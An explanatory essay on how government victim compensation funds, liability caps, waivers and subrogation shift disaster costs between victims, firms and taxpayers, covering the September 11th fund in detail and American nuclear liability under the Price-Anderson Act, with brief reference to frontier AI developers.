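# Government compensation funds for mass-casualty disasters and the liability of the firms responsible

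## How a compensation fund changes who pays and who can be sued

A compensation fund pays the victims of an event by administrative decision, without a lawsuit. Governments have set up such funds after terrorist attacks, industrial accidents and harm from medicines. The best known is the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund, which the United States Congress created in 2001. The law that pays the victims often also restricts their right to sue the companies involved, so it may protect those responsible for the harm. The extent of this protection varies widely between schemes. How far a fund should limit lawsuits is now also a question for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

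Where no fund exists, victims depend on tort law, which lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury for money, called damages. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Economics of U.S. Tort Liability* (2003) reports that defenders of the American system value it for compensating the injured, making products safer and punishing egregious behaviour. A fund can compensate the injured, but whether anything still serves the other two purposes depends on what happens to the lawsuits.

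### What a victim has to prove

Most claims for accidental injury rest on negligence. The victim must show that the defendant owed a duty to take reasonable care and breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that the injury is a loss for which courts award damages. The duty is often easy to establish. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. Breaching a safety statute or departing from the industry's own standards is strong evidence of carelessness. Victims typically cannot recover for harm that nobody could have foreseen.

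Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it took every reasonable precaution, so the victim must prove only causation and loss. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and are reluctant to extend it to other activities. For defective products, they apply a mix of strict and negligence-like standards that varies by state.

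Under either rule, the plaintiff must still prove causation. Traditionally, the defendant pays if the probability that it caused the loss exceeds 50%, and otherwise pays nothing. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey of the economics of tort law, describes the odd results of this test. If a factory's emissions cause 40% of the cancers in a town and doctors can't tell which ones, no patient can show that the factory probably caused their cancer. The factory therefore owes nothing and has no financial reason to clean up. If the share were 60%, it would owe damages for every case, including the four in ten it did not cause. Courts have sometimes avoided this problem by making a defendant pay in proportion to the probability that it caused the loss, which in principle restores the right incentive if the court can estimate that probability.

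### Why mass disasters strain the courts

A disaster with thousands of victims makes all of this harder. The victims may live in different jurisdictions, and several firms may have contributed to the harm, each of which can blame the others. The process is also slow and expensive. Van der Merwe and colleagues put the time from filing a claim to final judgment at several years or even decades in some cases, and most viable claims settle before then. Shavell cites estimates that lawyers, courts and the parties' time cost a dollar or more for every dollar that a victim receives.

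A firm can pay no more than its assets and insurance cover, so victims who win early may collect in full while those whose illness appears later find little left. Even a solvent firm may not have to pay for all the harm it caused, because judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms on the ground that "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability would be unfair.

A legislature that wants victims to have money within months therefore has good reason to pay them itself. It may also want to save the industry. Sebok (2004) notes in *The Special Master's Report on the September 11th Victims Compensation Fund* that the 2001 statute limited the airlines' liability so that they might stay in business, and created a fund whose claimants gave up the right to sue; Congress could have done either without the other.

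### Why a fund alone does not protect the firm

Under the traditional American collateral source rule, money that a victim receives from an independent source, such as an insurance policy, does not reduce what the defendant owes. *State-Provided Special Education and Therapy* (1997) quotes the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, as providing that such payments "are not credited against the tortfeasor's liability". A victim may therefore be paid twice for one injury, unless whoever paid first has a right to reimbursement. Many states have since cut the rule back, according to Justia's *Offsetting Payments from Collateral Sources*. Still, where a fund shields a firm completely, that protection must come from some further legal provision.

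Several funds set up after mass shootings in the United States, largely from donations, paid victims without requiring anything in return. Heaton, Waggoner and Morikawa compare a number of these funds in *Victim Compensation Funds and Tort Litigation Following Incidents of Mass Violence*. The fund set up after the 2012 cinema shooting in Aurora, Colorado, paid $220,000 to the family of each of the twelve people killed and left them free to sue. Victims filed at least 22 lawsuits, some before the fund had settled its final payment plan.

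At Virginia Tech, a university where a student killed 32 people, a similar fund paid each bereaved family $208,000, and only two of roughly 200 potential claimants sued the university. The fund was at most part of the reason so few sued. Virginia law caps damages against the state at $100,000, and when a jury awarded the two plaintiffs $4 million, the trial court cut the sum to that figure. The state's Supreme Court later overturned the reduced award too, reasoning that the state had no duty to warn students that the gunman might turn violent. After the shooting at Columbine High School in Colorado, a court dismissed the suit against school officials because the law gave them immunity. All three rules would have had the same effect without a fund.

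Funds seem to discourage some lawsuits. Heaton and colleagues asked 1,558 American adults to imagine that a mass shooting at a concert had injured a friend or relative, and varied at random whether a fund existed and how much it paid. Respondents were less inclined to sue when a fund paid, even if they did not have to give up the right to sue, and the effect depended on the size of the payment relative to the economic loss. A substantial fraction said they would sue even after full compensation for that loss, some because they feared later costs and others because they wanted someone held to account. Answers to a hypothetical question about a crime may be a poor guide to what people do after an industrial accident with a rich corporate defendant.

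### The legal devices

Seven mechanisms determine how a disaster's cost shifts between victims, firms and the government. Their effects differ, but public debate tends to lump them together under words like "bailout" or "protection".

| Device | What it does | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver (or release) | The victim surrenders the right to sue in return for payment | The fund, for victims who accept |
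| Liability cap | Sets a legal maximum on what a defendant can be made to pay for one event | The defendant up to the cap; beyond it the victims, or a fund |
| Immunity | Bars all suits against a defendant for certain harms | The victims, or a fund |
| Channelling | Places all liability, or its whole cost, on one party | The chosen party |
| Indemnity | One party, here usually the government, promises to pay another's liabilities | The party that made the promise |
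| Subrogation | Whoever paid a victim may bring that victim's claim against the wrongdoer | The wrongdoer, if the claim succeeds |
| Recoupment | The government recovers a fund's cost from firms, for instance by a levy | The firms that pay |

The first five can reduce what a firm pays, while subrogation and recoupment shift the cost back to the firm. Unlike a cap or an immunity, a waiver requires the victim's consent, so a fund that offers too little will collect few waivers and give the firm little protection. A cap binds every victim, including those who would have refused any offer.

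Indemnity and immunity are easily confused because the firm may pay nothing under either. An immunity bars the victim's claim, while an indemnity lets the victim sue the firm and collect any damages, with the government covering the cost. The victim's compensation is more secure under an indemnity, and a court may still establish publicly what the firm did wrong, which matters to people who sue for reasons other than money.

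Channelling can protect one firm at another's expense. Suppose a defective pump causes an accident at a chemical plant, and the law channels all liability to the plant's operator. The pump's manufacturer is as protected from liability as if it had immunity, but the victims lose no compensation as long as the operator can pay.

The statute's wording determines whether the government can sue the firm after a victim waives the right to do so. If the waiver extinguishes the claim, the government has nothing to take over through subrogation. If the statute instead transfers the claim to the government, the victim can no longer sue the firm, but the government can. Two funds could therefore look the same to the victims they pay even though only one leaves the firm open to suit on those claims.

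No-fault compensation, meaning payment that does not depend on proof that anyone was to blame, does not require any of these devices. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a policy report on harm from AI agents, treats immunity as a "carrot" that a government might offer companies in exchange for audits and disclosure, and no-fault payment as a separate "net" for victims. A country could adopt no-fault payment and still allow every lawsuit.

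### Liability as a reason to take care

The usual objection to protecting firms from liability is that liability makes them careful. In the standard model behind this objection, a firm spends x on care, an accident occurs with probability p(x), which falls as x rises, and an accident causes harm h. Society does best when the cost of care plus the expected harm, x + p(x)h, is as small as possible. That happens at the level of care x*, where one more dollar of care reduces expected harm by exactly a dollar. Under strict liability the firm pays h after every accident, so its own expected costs are also x + p(x)h, and it chooses x* to minimize them.

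A negligence rule produces the same level of care if courts set the standard correctly, because a firm that meets the standard owes nothing. But a careful firm then pays for none of the accidents that still occur, so it engages in the dangerous activity more than it should.

All this assumes that the firm can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyses what happens when it cannot. A party with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because it loses everything either way. If the firm's assets y are less than h, it minimises x + p(x)y and spends too little on care. It may also enter businesses that it should stay out of. In one of the paper's examples, an electric utility builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because the utility can lose no more than its $100 million in assets.

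In a hypothetical example, a precaution costs $15 million and cuts the probability of a $10 billion accident from 2% to 1%. It reduces expected harm by $100 million, so the firm ought to take it. But a firm with only $1 billion in assets would decline under strict liability, because the precaution would reduce its expected liability by only $10 million (1% of $1 billion). Under negligence, the same firm would take the precaution, because doing so would eliminate its entire expected liability of $20 million (2% of $1 billion). Shavell derives the general result that incentives to take precautions are stronger under negligence and persist under a moderate shortage of assets, but not a severe one. If the firm has only $500 million, its expected liability falls to $10 million, less than the precaution costs, and it would decline under both rules.

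A firm with few assets has little reason to buy liability insurance. In the example of the party with $30,000, seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that the party would never have borne. If a government makes insurance compulsory, the firm's level of care depends on whether the insurer can observe its precautions. If the insurer can observe them and price them into the premium, the firm takes proper care. If it cannot, the firm takes less care because someone else bears the loss, a problem known as moral hazard. Shavell imagines a utility worth $200 million that must carry a $1 billion policy. With full cover, it may skip extra safety inspections that it would have paid for if its own $200 million were at stake. In the model, a firm with compulsory full insurance takes no care at all if the insurer cannot observe its precautions.

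A government that indemnifies a firm for free is like that insurer, except that it collects no premium, so the firm also has no financial reason to stay out of an activity that is too dangerous to be worthwhile. But a fund gives the firm no new reason to be careless if it leaves the victims' lawsuits alone or takes them over by subrogation. Shavell discusses a publicly financed insurance fund only as a remedy for victims who would otherwise go unpaid. The remedies for careless injurers are different, and include compulsory insurance, minimum asset requirements, direct safety regulation and criminal liability.

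How much deterrence a society loses by restricting lawsuits is debatable. According to Shavell, lawsuits are socially worthwhile only if the prospect of being sued prevents harm worth more than the combined cost of litigation and extra care. Car accidents account for about half of American tort litigation, and much of it could be wasteful because the risk of injury and criminal penalties already gives drivers reason to be careful. A defender of liability limits can make a similar argument about a firm under a strict safety regulator. Damages beyond what a firm owns also add no deterrence. If a catastrophe's damages are many times what the firm owns, most of the deterrent was missing before any legislature limited liability, and van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that regulation has to supply it. These arguments are theoretical, and the measured effects on safety are a separate question.

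### What a firm can expect to pay

The devices can all be put into one expression. If the remaining claims stand or fall together, the expected payment of a firm and its insurer after a disaster is

q × min((1 − a)D, C, W) + R

Here D is the total damage, a is the share of it for which no victim or government can still sue the firm, and q is the probability that the remaining claims succeed. C is the liability cap, W is what the firm and its insurance can pay, and R is the expected recoupment. "Min" means the smallest of the three amounts in the brackets.

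Suppose a disaster causes $10 billion in damage and the claims against the firm responsible have an even chance of succeeding. There is no cap or recoupment, and the firm has ample assets. Its expected payment is 0.5 × $10 billion, or $5 billion. If victims with 90% of the damage sign waivers that extinguish their claims, the remaining claims cover $1 billion and the expected payment drops to $0.5 billion. A levy that recovered $4.5 billion from the firm would cancel this saving.

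Waivers and immunities raise a. Subrogation keeps a down because the government can still sue on the claims it has taken over. Money it wins this way counts in the first term, so R covers only money recovered by other routes, such as levies. For the firm, an indemnity that starts above a certain sum works like a cap at that sum, though the victims still receive the rest. Channelling sets a to 1 for the firms it relieves and leaves one party liable for the entire D.

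Because only the smallest amount in the brackets counts, some legal protections save the firm no money. A cap above W does not change the expected payment, and neither do waivers if the disaster is large enough. For example, if the damage is twenty times what the firm and its insurer can pay, waivers covering 90% of it still leave claims worth twice what they can pay. Waivers might even raise q if the victims who refuse the fund's offer have the strongest cases.

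The condition that all claims succeed or fail together fits a disaster with a single disputed cause, such as a design decision that a court will find either negligent or not. Where thousands of claims each depend on their own facts, the firm will almost certainly lose some and win others, and the expression becomes roughly min(q(1 − a)D, C, W) + R. If damage is $10 billion, each claim has a 50% chance of success, $4 billion is available to pay claims, and there are no waivers, cap or recoupment, then claims that succeed or fail together cost the firm and its insurer $2 billion on average, while independent claims cost them nearly the full $4 billion. Both versions leave out legal fees, fines and lost business, which waivers and caps on damages do not remove.

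## The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund

The *Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act* (2001) created the September 11th fund and included a waiver, a liability cap and a right of subrogation. President George W. Bush signed it on September 22, eleven days after hijackers crashed two airliners into the World Trade Center in New York, one into the Pentagon and one into a field near Shanksville, Pennsylvania.

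### One statute for the airlines and the victims

Most of the Act was about airlines. The government would pay them $5 billion in cash for losses from the grounding of flights and the attacks' other effects through the end of the year, and guarantee up to $10 billion in loans. Sebok (2001), writing two days after the signing, noted that the media were calling it a $15 billion "rescue plan". The provisions for victims came near the end, in Title IV.

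Section 408 of the act that created the fund capped each airline's liability for the crashes at the limit of its liability insurance. The cap covered both ordinary and punitive damages, including claims for destroyed buildings as well as deaths. Congress also replaced the usual state-law claims with a single federal one, which victims could bring only in the federal trial court in Manhattan. That court would apply the law of the state where each plane had crashed, so victims who sued still had to prove roughly the same things as any other accident victim.

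Congress set no limit on the fund and committed the government in advance to pay whatever a special master appointed by the Attorney General decided to award. The total cost was unknown. The Congressional Research Service's *The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund of 2001* (2002) cites press reports in which insurance experts initially said claims could reach $18 billion. By March 2002, the press estimate was $6 billion.

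The airlines paid nothing for the liability cap, so R was zero in the expression for a firm's expected payment. They did not have to pay a levy, repay the fund or make any safety commitment in return. Congress did attach conditions to the loans. A borrower had to freeze the pay of most employees who had earned more than $300,000 in 2000, and the government could take shares or warrants in return for its risk. But the cap protected an airline whether or not it borrowed.

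For later attacks, Congress combined a liability cap with an indemnity. If terrorists struck an airline within the next 180 days, the Secretary of Transportation could cap its liability to people other than passengers at $100 million, and the government would be responsible for anything above that. Congress later extended this rule through 2003. Section 408 provided no such indemnity for September 11. A company whose building had burned that day could collect from an airline only up to the limit of the airline's insurance, and could collect nothing from the fund, which paid only for deaths and physical injuries.

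### How a claim worked

The Attorney General appointed Kenneth Feinberg, a lawyer with long experience of mass litigation, as special master in November 2001. In *Final Report of the Special Master*, Feinberg, Biros and colleagues (2004) gave a full account of how they ran the fund. They handled each claim in four steps: they determined eligibility, calculated losses, deducted other benefits, and paid the claimant. The claimant also lost the right to sue during this process.

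**Eligibility.** The fund was open to the passengers and crew of the four planes, other than the hijackers, and to people who were at a crash site during the attacks or in their "immediate aftermath" and suffered physical harm. A personal representative filed the claim for someone who had died. Congress did not define the key terms, so the regulations defined the immediate aftermath as 12 hours, or 96 hours for rescue workers. For the World Trade Center, Feinberg's staff drew a zone around the area where large debris had fallen and added a block on each side. An injured person normally needed medical records showing treatment within 24 hours, or 72 hours if the injury had not been obvious or care had not been available. Feinberg could extend the time further for rescue workers.

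The fund did not cover psychological injury alone or the risk of a future illness. Feinberg excluded future illness because of the waiver, which would have left a person who claimed before an illness appeared with too little money and no right to sue later. A person who never fell ill would have received too much.

**Losses.** Congress barred the special master from considering anyone's negligence, so a claimant had to prove only the harm and its size. For a death, the largest part of the award was usually lost earnings. The fund started from the victim's income, in most cases an average for 1998 to 2001, and projected it over the rest of an average working life. It assumed yearly growth of 2% for inflation and 1% for productivity, plus the pay rises typical of the victim's age. It then deducted tax, a 3% allowance for unemployment, and the share of the income that the victim would have spent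 on himself or herself. In simplified form, the economic loss was

E = Σ Yₜ(1 − τ)(1 − u)(1 − c) / (1 + r)ᵗ

where Yₜ is projected pay and benefits in year t, τ is the tax rate, u is the allowance for unemployment, c is the victim's own consumption, r is the discount rate, and the sum runs over the remaining working years. The fund applied men's working lives and growth rates to women too, because both were higher.

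The standard calculation excluded income above $231,000, which put a person in the top 2% of American earners. Families of higher earners could ask for a hearing and an individual calculation, and the fund departed from the standard method in many such cases, according to the *Final Report*. Some of these families sued anyway, arguing that Feinberg had in effect capped their awards. Judge Alvin Hellerstein, who also presided over the lawsuits against the airlines, dismissed the case in May 2003. The appeals court upheld the dismissal that September, ruling that an unofficial cap would violate the statute but that Feinberg had not imposed one.

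For pain and suffering, the fund awarded a standard $250,000 for each death and a further $100,000 for the spouse and for each dependant, because Feinberg saw no way to say that one family had suffered more than another. The $250,000 was close to what federal programmes paid when a soldier or police officer died on duty. Awards to the injured for pain and suffering ranged from $500 to $6 million.

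Congress required the special master to subtract life insurance, pensions, death benefits and government payments related to the attacks from awards, the opposite of the traditional collateral source rule. The deductions reduced the fund's payments by $2.9 billion, or 29% of the losses it had calculated. Many families complained that the deductions punished people who had planned ahead. Feinberg softened their effect where he could, for instance by not deducting victims' own pension contributions. The fund did not deduct charitable gifts.

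**A worked award.** The fund published tables from which families could estimate their awards. *Question regarding Presumed Loss Tables* (2002), a query to the fund from someone helping several families, mentions the figure for an unmarried 35-year-old with no dependants and a salary of $25,000. It was $429,040. The standard award for pain and suffering accounts for $250,000 of that, which leaves $179,040 for lost earnings. Suppose that the burial cost $10,000 and that the family received $25,000 from a life insurance policy, the amount that the Department of Justice used in its own guidance. The award would then be

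$429,040 + $10,000 − $25,000 = $414,040.

With a $200,000 policy, the same calculation gives $239,040. This is slightly below the $250,000 minimum that Feinberg intended for most bereaved families, according to the final regulations of the Department of Justice (2002). If the victim had left a spouse and two children, the award for pain and suffering alone would have been $550,000. The award for lost earnings would also have been higher, because married people spend a smaller share of their income on themselves.

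Under the statute, claimants gave up the right to sue when they submitted a claim, before they knew what the fund would pay. The special master's decision was final, and no court could review the amount. Families who had already sued had to withdraw their suits by March 21, 2002, to be eligible.

This put families in a difficult position, and Feinberg did a good deal to ease it. The regulations treated a claim as submitted only once his staff had judged it "substantially complete". Until then, a family could send in documents, meet the staff and get a realistic estimate without losing anything. Families could also choose either to receive a standard award within 45 days and then appeal, or to go straight to a hearing, with no appeal afterwards. Under either procedure, they could choose between the fund and the courts with much better information than the statute alone would have given them.

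As first enacted, the waiver would have barred families who accepted an award from suing anyone, even the terrorists. In November 2001, Congress added an exception for suits against any "knowing participant" in a conspiracy to hijack an aircraft or commit a terrorist act. A family could then accept an award and still sue al-Qaeda, but not the airline, the airport, the passenger-screening company or the maker of the plane.

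### What the fund paid

The first fund took claims until December 2003 and finished its work the following year. It paid $7.049 billion to the families of 2,880 people killed and to 2,680 people injured. Awards averaged more than $2 million for a death and nearly $400,000 for an injury. JURIST's *9/11 victim compensation report released; shows success, inequities* (2004) puts the number of possible death claims at 2,973, so about 97% of the eligible families joined.

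Feinberg and colleagues attributed this to the uncertainty and delay of litigation, the detailed estimates families could get in advance, staff help with claims, the chance to be heard in person, and the prospect of a definite end. The fund held 3,962 hearings, few longer than two hours, and many claimants felt they would have been denied due process without one. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield later studied the families' own reasons and found them more mixed.

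The 97% participation rate reflects both confidence in the fund and the limit Congress had placed on lawsuits against the airlines. Congress capped the airlines' liability at their insurance coverage, so plaintiffs were competing for a fixed amount of money. The Congressional Research Service warned of a "race to the courthouse", in which early winners would collect in full and later ones might get nothing. Without the cap on liability, an equally generous fund might have attracted fewer people.

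Feinberg came to doubt the fund's practice of linking awards to earnings. In his final report, he recommended that any future fund pay every victim the same amount, according to CBS News' *9/11 Fund Chief Faults Payments*. Linking awards to earnings had led families to compare the value placed on their dead. But it also had a legal purpose, because families can more easily accept a waiver of their right to sue when the award resembles what a court might give. This mattered most for the families of high earners, who had the most to gain from suing.

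### Who bore the losses

The fund provided only part of the compensation for the attacks. In 2004, RAND's *Compensation for Losses from the 9/11 Attacks*, by Lloyd Dixon and Rachel Kaganoff Stern, put payments to victims of all kinds at $38.1 billion. Insurers had paid $19.6 billion, governments $15.8 billion and charities $2.7 billion. Victims had not yet received any money through the courts. These totals exclude aid to airlines and the repair of public buildings and infrastructure, and Dixon and Stern call them rough estimates.

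Businesses received $23.3 billion, or 61% of the total, mostly from their own insurance. The seriously injured and the families of those killed received $10.6 billion. Compensation averaged $3.1 million for each civilian killed or seriously injured, of which the fund paid 69%, insurance 23% and charities 8%. The family of a firefighter or police officer probably received about $1.1 million more than a civilian family with a similar economic loss, because of large donations and extra government benefits.

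It is harder to say whether the fund paid as much as a court would have. RAND compared its awards for pain and suffering with jury verdicts in a sample of fatal aviation cases from the mid-1990s and found the fund's awards substantially lower. But judges often reduce verdicts, and most cases settle for less than a jury would give. The families in those cases were also suing over ordinary crashes, in which the airline, not hijackers, controlled the plane.

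### The families and companies that sued

In November 2001, before the lawsuits got under way, Congress extended the airlines' liability cap to aircraft manufacturers, airport owners and anyone with a property interest in the World Trade Center. It also capped New York City's liability at $350 million or the city's insurance cover, whichever was greater. The November law expressly excluded the private companies that had screened passengers at the airports, which had perhaps the most direct part of any defendant in what had gone wrong. Congress extended the cap to them a year later.

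The plaintiffs had a difficult case. After an ordinary crash, a jury may infer that the airline was careless, because planes under an airline's control do not usually crash unless someone was careless. As the Congressional Research Service pointed out, the airlines could answer that hijackers had been in control of the planes. Plaintiffs would have to prove some earlier failure, such as letting the hijackers board. A few states made aircraft owners strictly liable for damage on the ground, but New York, Pennsylvania and Virginia did not.

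The airlines also argued that they owed no duty of care to people in the buildings. Judge Hellerstein rejected this argument in September 2003, in *In re September 11 Litigation*. He reasoned that an airline could foresee that hijackers might crash a plane and kill people on the ground, even if terrorists had never before used airliners as weapons. He also allowed claims to proceed against the screening companies, against Boeing over the design of its cockpit doors, and against the operators of the World Trade Center. He did not decide whether any of the defendants had been careless.

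Congress's cap on liability may have helped the plaintiffs here, because New York courts are reluctant to recognise a duty that would expose a defendant to unlimited liability.

None of the death and injury claims reached a jury. By 2009, more than 90 had settled for about $500 million in total, an average of more than $5 million each. The family of Mark Bavis, a passenger on one of the planes that hit the World Trade Center, was the last to settle, in 2011, shortly before the trial was due to begin.

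The families who refused the fund and sued do not appear to have done badly. Their settlements were much larger than the fund's average award of about $2.1 million for a death, but part of the gap arises because the fund's figure is what remained after deductions. The average loss the fund calculated for a death was $2.9 million. Plaintiffs also had to pay their lawyers and wait for years, and they may have had larger losses to begin with.

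The biggest claims were for property. Insurers that had paid for destroyed buildings and businesses took over their customers' claims and sued the airlines, the screening companies and others. In 2010, most of the property plaintiffs settled for $1.2 billion. The developer Larry Silverstein, whose companies held the lease on the World Trade Center, objected because the settlement would count against the cap, leaving less insurance for his own claim. The federal appeals court in New York upheld the settlement in 2011. A contrary ruling would almost certainly have defeated the purpose of the cap, because defendants who settled with one group would have risked paying the same insurance limit again to the next.

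Silverstein's companies kept suing, but their main obstacle was their own insurance. They had already received more than $4 billion for the buildings, and New York is among the states that have cut back the collateral source rule. Hellerstein held in 2013 that the insurance money had to be deducted from any damages. The appeals court accepted that principle in 2015 but sent the calculation back to him, and the companies settled in 2017 for about $95 million. Cantor Fitzgerald, a brokerage firm that lost 658 employees, settled its business claims against American Airlines for $135 million in 2013.

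### What the waiver did and what the cap did

American and United each carried about $1.5 billion of liability insurance per aircraft, so roughly $3 billion was available for the two planes that hit the World Trade Center. RAND put the damage to business property in New York City at $16 billion. The fund's waivers did not cover claims for that damage, because the fund did not pay for property. If Congress had created the fund without the liability cap, the airlines would still have faced property claims worth more than five times their insurance.

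The waiver mainly helped the insurers. Because the airlines' liability was capped at their insurance coverage, the insurers would pay any damages, so a family that gave up its claim saved the airline very little but could save the insurers a lot. The settlements above total roughly $1.9 billion, well below the $3 billion of cover. If the 2,880 families in the fund had instead sued and settled for just $1 million each, they would have cost the defendants another $2.9 billion, more than enough to exhaust the remaining cover for the two New York planes. The waivers also helped everyone who did sue, by reducing the number of claims on the same insurance.

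| Claimants | What the waiver did | What the cap did | What they received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families and injured people who joined the fund | Ended their claims against everyone except terrorists | Limited what the government could recover on their claims | $7.049 billion from the fund |
| Families and injured people who sued | Left their claims alone | Limited them to a share of the insurance | About $500 million in settlements |
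| Property owners and their insurers | Left their claims alone | Limited them to a share of the insurance | About $1.4 billion in settlements |

The liability cap encouraged families to sign the waiver by making lawsuits less attractive. The fund also made the cap easier to defend politically, because it gave the bereaved another source of compensation.

### The government's right to sue

Section 409 of the Act gives the United States a right of subrogation for any claim the fund paid, so the government could have sued an airline, a screening company or a terrorist to recover the money it had spent.

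The November 2001 amendment made clear that the caps also applied to claims by the government. Even so, the government's right to sue under section 409 could have been worth a few billion dollars, and using it would have led a court to examine the airlines' conduct on behalf of nearly all the dead. The government is not publicly known to have sued any airline under that section.

The government had good reasons not to use its right of subrogation. Any money it won would have come from the same insurance that the remaining families relied on. It would also have been suing companies that it was supporting with cash and loans, and it would have faced the same problems of proof as any other plaintiff. But the financial result for the defendants was the same as if the waivers had extinguished the claims. Although subrogation in principle kept a, the share of the damage for which nobody can still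 sue, close to zero, in practice a included almost every death.

### The people who became ill later

The first fund excluded people whose illness had not yet appeared, although thousands of rescue and clean-up workers had breathed the dust at the site. In its 2004 study, RAND named these workers' long-term health as the greatest concern and noted that they might have to sue. Many did, and in 2010 more than 10,000 of them settled with New York City and its contractors for at least $625 million. The money came from an insurance company that the federal government had financed, so taxpayers covered the cost of the settlement, as they would under an indemnity.

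Congress then reopened the fund through the Zadroga Act, named after a New York police officer who died after working at the site. President Obama signed the Act on January 2, 2011, according to the Federal Register's *James Zadroga 9/11 Health and Compensation Act of 2010* (2011). The reopened fund covers people who became ill after exposure at the crash sites or in the surrounding area, and it allows a much longer period of exposure than the original 12 or 96 hours. It still calculates an award as economic plus non-economic loss, minus payments from other sources, and claimants still give up the right to sue. The Act also limited liability for claims arising from debris removal.

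Congress made an open-ended funding commitment to the first September 11th Victim Compensation Fund, but initially gave the reopened fund a fixed $2.775 billion. The reopened fund warned claimants that it might reduce awards if it expected too many claims. Claimants therefore gave up a legal right in return for a payment whose size depended on how many other people fell ill.

Congress added $4.6 billion in 2015. The Department of Justice's *James Zadroga 9/11 Victim Compensation Fund Reauthorization Act* (2016) set out rules for the fund to resume paying full compensation, with new limits on some parts of an award. That money also ran short. In February 2019, the fund announced it would cut pending awards by half and later ones by 70%. After a public campaign by sick workers, Congress made the funding open-ended that July, extended the deadline for claims to October 2090 and restored the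 reduced awards. The reopened fund has now paid considerably more than the first one, with no contribution from the airlines or their insurers.

### Did the victims pay for the airlines' rescue?

Critics of the 2001 Act argue that it protected the airlines at the victims' expense. Within eleven days of the attacks, before anyone had investigated how the hijackers got on board, Congress gave the airlines $5 billion in cash and limited their liability. Bereaved families had to give up their claims to receive compensation from the fund, which reduced their awards by the value of any life insurance. If they declined, they had to compete in court for a limited pool of insurance money.

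The usual reply is that the families gave up very little, because negligence would have been difficult to prove, the cases would have taken years, and the airlines could not have paid in full anyway. The fund calculated losses of nearly $10 billion for the people it compensated, and property owners in New York lost another $16 billion. If all of them had sued and won, the $3 billion of insurance on the two planes that struck the city would have covered about 12 cents of each dollar. A few of the deaths happened elsewhere, but excluding them would change the figure only slightly. The airlines' own assets would not have added much. United's parent company filed for bankruptcy in December 2002, even with its liability capped.

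The reply is convincing as far as money for the families is concerned. Almost all the families probably received more from the fund, and sooner, than they would have by competing for the insurance money. Taxpayers, rather than the families, bore most of the cost of protecting the airlines. Owners of destroyed property have a stronger case that they paid for the rescue, because the cap limited their claims and the fund did not compensate them, although their own insurance covered much of the loss.

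The reply explains why the airlines needed a cap, but it is a weaker justification for capping the liability of Boeing and the airport owners, whose survival was not in the same doubt in November 2001. It also does not explain why the airlines' insurers, who had collected premiums to cover this kind of liability, should have kept the money they saved when claimants waived their right to sue. A levy on the industry or a negotiated contribution from the insurers could have recovered some of that money without bankrupting anyone.

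The Act also deprived some families of the trial they had wanted to establish who had let the hijackers through, a loss that a larger award could not have made up for. The settlements meant that no trial took place. Public inquiries, especially the 9/11 Commission, investigated the failures in detail but could not hold a company liable.

The effect on safety is less clear. The liability cap was enacted after the attacks, so it could not have made anyone less careful beforehand. It may affect what airlines expect after a future attack, and RAND noted that the threat of liability can give firms a reason to invest in security. In aviation, however, the government largely took over security. The November 2001 law that extended the cap also moved passenger screening from private contractors to a new federal agency, so the companies that could have learned the most from a lawsuit soon stopped doing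 the screening.

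## Nuclear accidents in the United States and Japan

The United States capped the nuclear industry's liability in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, before most of the country's plants were built, whereas airlines obtained their cap only after the September 11 hijackings. Japan passed its own nuclear liability law in 1961. Both laws set in advance who would pay for a reactor accident. The American law limits what the whole industry can owe for one accident, while the Japanese law makes the plant's operator liable without limit. The 2011 Fukushima accident, which caused far more damage than any American reactor has, tested the Japanese rule.

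### Why the industry wanted a cap

In the mid-1950s, the American government wanted private companies to build nuclear power plants, but the companies feared an accident that would bankrupt them. A 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory study estimated that the worst case might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Reactor manufacturers told Congress that they would leave the field unless it limited their liability.

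Insurers were also wary. They prefer to cover many similar risks with a long record of claims, but the nuclear industry had only a handful of plants, no such record and potentially ruinous losses. Insurers formed pools in which many companies shared each risk. The pools could offer $60 million in coverage per plant, less than 1% of Brookhaven's worst-case estimate.

Congress filled part of the gap with a government indemnity of up to $500 million above the insurance, and it capped liability at the combined total of $560 million. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), the industry considers the liability limits a prerequisite for building any new American reactor.

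### Who pays after an American accident

Private money has since replaced most of the government money. The owner of a large reactor must buy as much liability insurance as the market offers, currently $500 million per site. If the damage exceeds that, every owner of a large reactor in the country owes a retrospective premium, a contribution due only after an accident.

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum for one accident |
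|---|---|---|
| Site insurance | Private insurers | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | Owners of all 95 reactors in the plan | $15.0 billion, or $158 million per reactor |
| 5% surcharge | The same owners | About $0.75 billion, or $7.9 million per reactor |
| Damage above the cap of about $16.3 billion | Whoever Congress chooses | No fixed amount |

A site with one reactor paid only about $1.1 million for its site insurance in 2025, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. Owners pay nothing for the second layer until an accident happens. The money would then arrive slowly, because no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, and at that rate the full premium would take more than six years to collect. The NRC can ask Congress to advance the money, and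 the premiums would later repay the Treasury with interest.

Retrospective premiums, which reactor operators owe after an accident, allowed the government to withdraw its indemnity. Congress's *Public Law 94-197* (1975) reduced the federal indemnity as private cover grew. Operators then owed at most $5 million per reactor after an accident. When the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982, the premiums came to $400 million, which together with $160 million of site insurance matched the original liability cap of $560 million. Since then, the cap has equaled the industry's total cover and risen with it.

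This arrangement spreads the cost so widely that the company at fault pays little more than its competitors. A company with a single reactor would owe at most $166 million in premiums and surcharge, whether the accident happened at its own plant or another. In the expression for what a firm and its insurer can expect to pay, C is therefore about $666 million for such a company. The $16.3 billion cap applies to the whole industry.

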